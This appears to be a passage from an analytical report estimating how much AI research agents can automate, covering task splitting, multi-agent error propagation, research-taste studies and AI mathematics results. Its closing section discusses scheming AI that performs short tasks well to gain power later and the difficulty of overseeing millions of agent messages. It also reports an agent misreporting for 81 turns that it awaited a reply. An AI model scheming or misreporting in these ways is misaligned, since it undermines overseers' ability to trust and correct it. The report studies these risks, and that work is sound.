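The rule works well at the extremes, but most research lies between them, where people can split a project but lose something when they do. Suppose an analyst treats every 40-hour and 160-hour task in the invented breakdown as a series of eight-hour pieces. The 16-hour share rises from 70% to 100%, although the researchers are doing the same work. The agents' totals change less, from 74% to 85% for the 40-hour agent and from 41% to 48% for the 3-hour agent.

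Even those increases are misleading, because they are measured in finished pieces and a project needs all of its pieces. The 160-hour investigation would become 20 eight-hour pieces, and the 40-hour agent succeeds on 78% of tasks of that length. If failures were independent, it would get all 20 right on the first attempt less than 1% of the time. On average, somebody would have to find and repair about four failed pieces. Choosing the pieces and combining the results also takes time. Whether long research tasks can become short ones therefore depends on how much extra work this adds.

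### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a nonprofit research group, tested an extreme form of task splitting with human participants. It wanted to know whether groups can solve hard problems by dividing them into sub-problems that make sense on their own, an idea it calls factored cognition. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment, in which 103 programmers volunteered between September and November 2018 to work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. When the time ran out, a new player who hadn't seen the earlier work took over.

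A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay teams started 40 puzzles and solved four in a total of 48 hours. That is an average of 72 minutes per puzzle started, which should have been enough for a single programmer to solve many of them. The comparison is rough, because the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a controlled comparison, and they think players might have improved with practice.

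The failures are more informative than the success rate. On one puzzle, 41 players working in turn made substantial progress over nearly seven hours in total, but they left an error in one line of the code. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. Another puzzle counted as unsolved because it had an exact answer and the players' final answer was off by about one part in a hundred million.

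A participant who later commented on the experiment remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step. Sometimes reading them took the whole turn. The turns that went well began with a defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Players started labeling their notes so others could skip parts, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of solving the puzzle.

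The result is a poor guide to agents that work for hours, because ten-minute turns are so short. If catching up takes six minutes, a worker has only four left for useful work, whereas an agent that spends an hour catching up in an eight-hour turn still has seven hours. Agents also read much faster than people, but that doesn't help if the earlier worker never wrote down a fact they need. This seems more likely in a research project than in a puzzle whose full statement everyone can see.

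Researchers on microtask programming try to design around the same problem. They want a crowd of strangers to build software together, so they give each person a small, self-contained job, such as writing one function, in a programming environment that is ready to use. A newcomer has to learn about one part of the program instead of the whole codebase. The designers recognize that such short contact leaves people knowing less about the project, and they try to compensate with continuous feedback and new ways to coordinate. This is promising for work that can be specified function by function. A research project often can't be specified that way, because what the next experiment should be depends on the results of the last one.

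### A million steps without an error

AI systems have since taken splitting much further than Ought's volunteers did, on a problem much better suited to it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually went wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

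The system, called MAKER, gives each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each prompt contains only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next call. MAKER discards any answer that is unusually long or has the wrong format, since both are signs of faulty reasoning. Each remaining answer counts as one vote, and MAKER collects answers for a move until one is three votes ahead of every other.

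If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins with a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, a system that took the first answer every time would make about a thousand errors in a million moves. Voting with k = 2 would reduce that to about one, and k = 3 would give a 99.9% chance of finishing without any. The real system used k = 3 and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one difficult step needed 18 rounds of voting.

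At three seconds a move, a person would need about 870 hours for the same puzzle, far longer than any task in METR's suites takes. But the puzzle isn't long in the sense that matters for research, because the position of the disks contains everything the next worker needs, so a handover loses no information. Each step also has only one right move, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly.

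Meyerson and colleagues chose the steps themselves and supplied the strategy in the prompt, to test execution separately from insight. They describe how to automatically find good ways to divide a task as an open question. In research, deciding how to divide the problem can be most of the work.

Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right one in 23% of cases. In the Hanoi experiment, two runs on the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, so voting could remove nearly all of them. But on METR's tasks, repeated runs of the same model usually all succeed or all fail. If the failed runs share a mistake, more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

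### Errors that pass from one piece to the next

Agents that share a less orderly task can pass their mistakes to one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required searching the web. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

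They describe a separate run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account after the colleague, sent the question to a different person, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each later step would have been reasonable if the agent had asked the right person.

When research is split into short tasks, where errors occur matters as much as how many there are. A check at the end would find them only after the agents had done most of the work. Going back a step and trying again would often not help, because in 56 of the 95 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A reviewer who read the plan early and compared it with the evidence as it came in could have caught more of the errors. In a laboratory, the reviewer would usually be a researcher,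 so the estimate should also include the hours spent reviewing.

The study has clear weaknesses. It includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often divided work fails. Claude, an AI model, read and classified all the runs, although its placement of the errors broadly agreed with earlier human labels. Many of the systems are older than the agents laboratories use now.

Together, the experiments support the page-of-notes test for whether rounds of debugging are separate tasks. They also add a second condition, that someone must be able to check each piece before the next one begins. Writing a prime test or moving a disk meets both conditions, and trying 50 training settings probably does too. Finding a bug in a large program fails the first condition, and following an unexplained result through a series of experiments often fails both.

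### The range the evidence supports

The table compares the invented breakdown with two others, one in which more of the hours go to short tasks and one in which more go to long ones. The first column gives the percentages of hours spent on tasks that take 0.5, 2, 8, 40 and 160 hours, in that order.

| Invented breakdown | Share up to 4 hours | Share up to 16 hours | Finished, 3-hour horizon | Finished, 40-hour horizon |
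|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 20, 10, 5 | 65% | 85% | 53% | 83% |
| 20, 25, 25, 20, 10 | 45% | 70% | 41% | 74% |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 25% | 45% | 27% | 59% |

All three are compatible with what AI researchers say about their work. A fair range for the share therefore seems to be a quarter to two-thirds with a 4-hour limit, and about 45% to 85% with a 16-hour limit. These ranges are judgments, not confidence intervals. Every researcher in Owen's interviews described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, which would be hard to reconcile with a much lower share unless nearly all of that work belonged to long problems. A much higher share would leave little time for long problems.

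The 3-hour column is the better guide to what agents can finish alone in a laboratory today, because it rests on tasks that researchers assigned. The 40-hour column assumes that all research is as easy to check as METR's tasks. If 40% of the hours at every task length went to hard-to-verify work, and the agent succeeded only a quarter as often on that work, its total on the middle breakdown would fall from 74% to 52%, much closer to the 41% from the 3-hour horizon. Even 41% may be too high for research as a whole, because researchers choose what to delegate and keep much of the hardest work for themselves.

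Few of the inputs are measurements.

| Input | Status |
|---|---|
| Hours at each task length | Assumed |
| 40-hour horizon | Partly measured; most of the human times behind it are estimates |
| 3-hour horizon | Inferred from OpenAI's success rates |
| Steepness of the curve | Inferred, mostly from tasks under 30 hours |
| Time for instructions | Assumed |
| Time for checking | Assumed, with GDPval's review times as a rough guide |
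| Where one task ends | Chosen by the analyst |

Other estimates of labor uplift suggest that this calculation misses some of the time agents save. By Amdahl's law, saving 11% of hours gives an uplift of only 1.1, saving 40% gives 1.7, and saving the full 74%, with no time spent on instructions or checking, gives 3.9. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift at Anthropic was 2.5, and Cotra's was about 10. Those estimates could be too high, but the calculation also counts no savings from a task unless an agent finishes it alone, and it assumes that a person otherwise starts again from nothing. An agent that gets two-thirds of the way through a 40-hour task and leaves usable code and notes may save its researcher several days.

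## Where the measurements mislead about research strategy

Hours are a sensible unit for estimating how much labor agents could take over, but the few hours a researcher spends choosing an idea can greatly change the value of the hundreds spent testing it. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for improving a language model, two of which would work. She has time to test only one, which takes 100 hours. If she picks at random, her chance of success is 20%. If five hours of reading and rough calculation raise that chance to 40%, they double the project's expected value while taking up less than 5% of its time.

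An agent that did all the testing and left the choice to her would save her 95% of the hours. An agent that also made the choice, but at random, would save her all of the hours and halve the project's expected value. By any measure based on hours, the second agent would have automated more.

The researcher could also get the same gain by testing faster. On average, the number of ideas that succeed is

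(hours available / hours per test) × chance that a tested idea works

Halving the time per test therefore helps as much as doubling each test's chance of success, as long as she doesn't run out of ideas or machines. Much of the disagreement about whether research judgment will remain a bottleneck is about how far faster testing can make up for weaker judgment about what to test.

### Why choices of direction are hard to learn

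Choosing a research direction and finding a bug can both take an afternoon, but feedback on the direction takes much longer. A programmer can test a guess about a bug in minutes and might make 20 such guesses in a day, while a researcher may wait a year to see how a direction turns out.

We would need about 100 scored choices to tell whether someone picks the better of two options 60% of the time or only half the time, because that many would bring the margin of error down to 10 percentage points. The programmer would make 100 scored choices in a week, but the researcher would need a century, and spending more hours on each choice wouldn't shorten that time.

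The results are also hard to interpret. If the chosen project fails, nobody learns whether the alternative would have failed too, and a success may be due to a good choice, a talented colleague or luck.

AI developers face the same shortage of scored choices when they train models. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a lack of clear signals for teaching or evaluating this kind of judgment. Developers who can't wait for the outcome have to use an earlier signal, such as experts' opinions of a proposal.

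### Ratings before and after the work

Experts' opinions of a proposal can change a lot once somebody has carried it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas from an earlier study in which reviewers had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

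The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
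|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Every score fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones, because with only 43 projects, the gap in the "after" columns could be due to chance.

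Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they saw the experiments, they could tell whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups and thought the projects followed the original ideas about equally closely. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had replaced expensive human evaluation with automatic evaluation, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

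The experiment is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and all the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. It is better evidence about how well experts can judge an idea from a proposal. Rating proposals is a short task that experts do regularly, yet their ratings correlated only weakly with the ratings the same ideas received after about 100 hours of work. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative. Training a model to write proposals that experts find exciting might therefore have made its research worse.

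### Predicting the result in minutes

Training on how past ideas turned out avoids this problem. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and their results on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method would win, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Models without the training did about as well as chance.

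This turns part of strategic judgment into a short task. Experts who tried the same predictions took about nine minutes for each, while carrying out an idea in the execution experiment took nearly 700 times as long. The training also avoids the wait for feedback, because other researchers already have the results. Six thousand outcomes are far more than one person could collect from their own projects.

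The majority view of five experts was right on only 22 of 45 pairs about language models, while the trained model was right on 29. Counting only the expert who did best on each topic raises the human score to 27. The model's lead of two to seven pairs is small and therefore uncertain.

Wen and colleagues also asked the model to predict whether each of 33 unpublished ideas from the execution experiment would beat a standard method. It was right in 21 cases, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If the 64% holds up, and one idea in each pair is worth having, a laboratory that used the model to choose would have 27% more successes than one that chose at random (0.636/0.5 ≈ 1.27). By the formula above, that is the same gain as running 27% more projects.

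Later studies support the finding that models can learn to make such predictions. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on similar pairs. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training.

By October 2026, the best models could make useful predictions of experiment results with no special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions and carried them out. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, the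 idea it ranks first would deliver on average 70% (√0.49) of the gain from the best idea available.

Every model underestimated large changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This matters for strategy because a few large improvements can be worth more than many small ones. Accuracy also varied widely by competition. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one and 2% on another.

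Knowledge of past experiments seems to help more than extra reasoning. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of experiments from three language-model projects and asked it to choose changes for a fourth. Having the records reduced the gap between its choices and the best option by 78%. An AI company has many such records, including failures it never published, so its models might predict experiment results better than these public tests suggest.

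Predictions are much less reliable in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted 14% to 26% of experimental results, and experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results were predictable. They were correct on 80% of those they judged most predictable and 5% of those they judged least predictable. The models lacked this ability, which a research manager needs to decide which experiments to skip.

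All of these tests start after someone has settled much of the strategy by choosing the goal, writing down the options and picking a way to score them. Researchers choosing between making a model cheaper to run and finding out why it sometimes deceives people have no common score for comparing the two.

### Will judgment remain the bottleneck?

People who expect judgment to remain the bottleneck can cite *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in the same areas pursued. The agents fell well short, and they were better at finding the directions a research community works on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it goes on to use. Epoch AI's staff saw the same weakness in their own tests, and METR's staff found none of the agents' evaluation designs useful.

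A comparison with what people chose could penalize an agent for noticing something that everyone else had missed. *IdeaTaste* addresses this with a blind review, in which experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals from agents whose ideas no human paper shared. The experts rated the proposals before anyone had carried them out, but the 2025 experiment suggests that such ratings are, if anything, too high for AI ideas.

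The opposing view is that models can learn judgment or make up for lacking it by running many more experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that they can learn it. The study separated judgment from coding by having a person or a model decide which experiments to run in each of eight AI research tasks, while the same coding agent carried them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. At least two experts attempted each task, and the comparison used the best attempt.

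Models have improved fastest at reaching a good result quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

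Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance and designed the tasks to give quick feedback. Their results cover the kind of judgment that is easiest to practice, and they don't measure whether a model would choose a problem worth 40 hours of computing. Within those limits, the results are strong evidence against the claim that all research judgment is beyond current models.

The case for running more experiments rests on systems like the one in Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Models generated hundreds of ideas, other software ran them, and the models then generated variations on those that worked. On one task, teaching a small model to solve mathematics problems, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best result from a student in a Stanford course given the same problem was 68.8%.

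On the second task, a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, the search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry in the original competition took 2.1 minutes. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because many people contributed to that record over a long period and the models are now about a year old. Still, 800 ideas from the best of these models did not make up for what the competitors knew.

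A search like this depends on short experiments. Each training run took 25 minutes, so 800 of them needed about 330 hours of computing. If each idea needed a four-month training run, as the decision about duplicate documents did in the first section's example, testing 800 ideas one after another would take 267 years. A company would have to test them on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. It would then have to decide which small tests to trust, which is a strategic choice that also has slow feedback.

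Predictions could replace some of the experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains models on predicted outcomes, so that training needs fewer real runs. But a model trained this way may learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates, and even Opus 5.5's predictions leave half of the variation in results unexplained.

On current evidence, AI models can match or beat experts at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed and results arrive within hours. There is no comparable evidence for choices that take months to test. Extra agents also don't make a long training run finish sooner. The scientists whose backlogs of untested hypotheses have grown would gain more from better ranking of those hypotheses than from new ones.

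### How measurement pulls research toward quick checks

Agents help most with work that a program can score, which changes what is worth working on. Suppose 100 hours of a researcher's time produce 1 unit of value on quickly checked problems and 3 units on slowly checked ones. If agents make her five times as productive on the quickly checked problems and no faster on the others, 100 hours there produce 5 units, more than the 3 from the others, so it makes sense for her to switch.

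If the best quick problems later run out and each result is worth only 40% as much as before, the quick work yields 2 units, and she should go back to the slow problems. But a laboratory that counts finished experiments still sees five times as many as it used to and has no reason to send her back.

Something similar happened when Si and colleagues, in addition to the search, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for ideas that scored well when tested. The average idea improved, but the best ideas, which are the right target for research, did not. The model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

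Citations have a similar weakness as a measure of good judgment. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick the more-cited of two papers from the same field and period. It was right 83% of the time on papers from 2025, all newer than its training data. They then used this model to train another one to propose ideas. But the first model reads abstracts, which usually report results, so it judges finished work. Papers on popular topics also get more citations, so a model trained on citations may avoid neglected topics.

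AI reviewers could strengthen this pull. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. If laboratories use such reviewers to keep up with what their agents produce, correct but unimportant work will pass review most easily.

### The medalists' objection

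Mathematicians have made the same argument about their own field. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared that AI companies harm the subject by treating its problems as a benchmark. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medalists don't dispute that models can solve such problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026).

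Problems usually become famous because known methods fail on them, so a person who solved one had usually found a new method that others could learn and use elsewhere. That made the solution good evidence of new understanding. A proof that an AI produces in a few hours may be just as correct, but it is weaker evidence that anyone understands more.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs, as they have with this one.

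Both sides accept that people will have a lot of interpreting to do, and a count of solved problems leaves out the hours this takes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that even mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October release of AI proofs "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, and if a mathematician needed 40 hours to understand each one, reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work.

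### Old problems and single prompts

OpenAI's results also show that human time can reveal little about how long an AI works. The company's unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that most attempts used a single prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

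METR's scale is based on people's successful attempts, so these problems can't be placed on it. Many of them had been open for a long time, but that doesn't mean people spent a long time working on them. A problem can stay open for 30 years because only three people ever tried it. Harder problems can take a mathematician nine years, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

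An earlier set of results is easier to interpret because OpenAI chose problems that mathematicians cared about. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, but points out that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release is more informative about this, with some progress on about 9% of the problems.

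Other results took far more work. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. According to a Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, this took thousands of agents and about 130 billion tokens. If 2,000 agents ran throughout, their combined runtime was 176,000 hours. So even when two problems would each take a person years, one can need three hours of AI work and the other many thousands.

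Finding the approach can also take longer than finding the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused OpenAI of imitating a method that he and a colleague had spent months developing with the help of AI. OpenAI denies that it had access to their work. Whoever is right, the 88 hours include only the agents' run, not any earlier research that showed which approach was worth trying.

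These results are encouraging for designs that confine AI to bounded tasks. People or software can check a proof on its own merits, however long a person would have needed to find it. The short-horizon share may therefore understate how much such systems could do, at least in mathematics. But mathematicians had already spent decades deciding which questions were worth asking, and OpenAI's model could start from those questions.

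### From short tasks to short-range aims

A system that does only short tasks may still have long-term aims. The scheming AI that Carlsmith describes would do its one-hour tasks well in order to gain power later. A system that cared only about the current task would also do them well, so researchers can't distinguish the two by their success on short tasks.

Short training episodes are somewhat better evidence, since the training never directly rewards an effect that comes after the episode ends. But they aren't conclusive either, because training rewards what a system does, and systems with different aims can behave the same way for as long as that behavior is rewarded.

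Not every part of a long project needs long-range aims. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, each call to the model could deal with a single move because people had written the strategy into the prompt. When people divide a research project into short tasks, someone still has to be responsible for the overall plan.

A program can handle part of the long-term planning while the model it calls does only short tasks. In the search by Si and colleagues, the model proposed ideas in response to each request, and the program kept the best ones, requested variations and repeated this for ten rounds. The whole system optimized over hundreds of experiments, although no single request lasted that long. A researcher who chooses what to try in each round can stop when the results look wrong. But if another AI makes those choices, limiting every worker to short tasks no longer makes the whole system short-term.

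People can also lose track of a plan that they could inspect in principle. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages. One person reading them at ten seconds each would need 7,500 hours, or nearly five working years.
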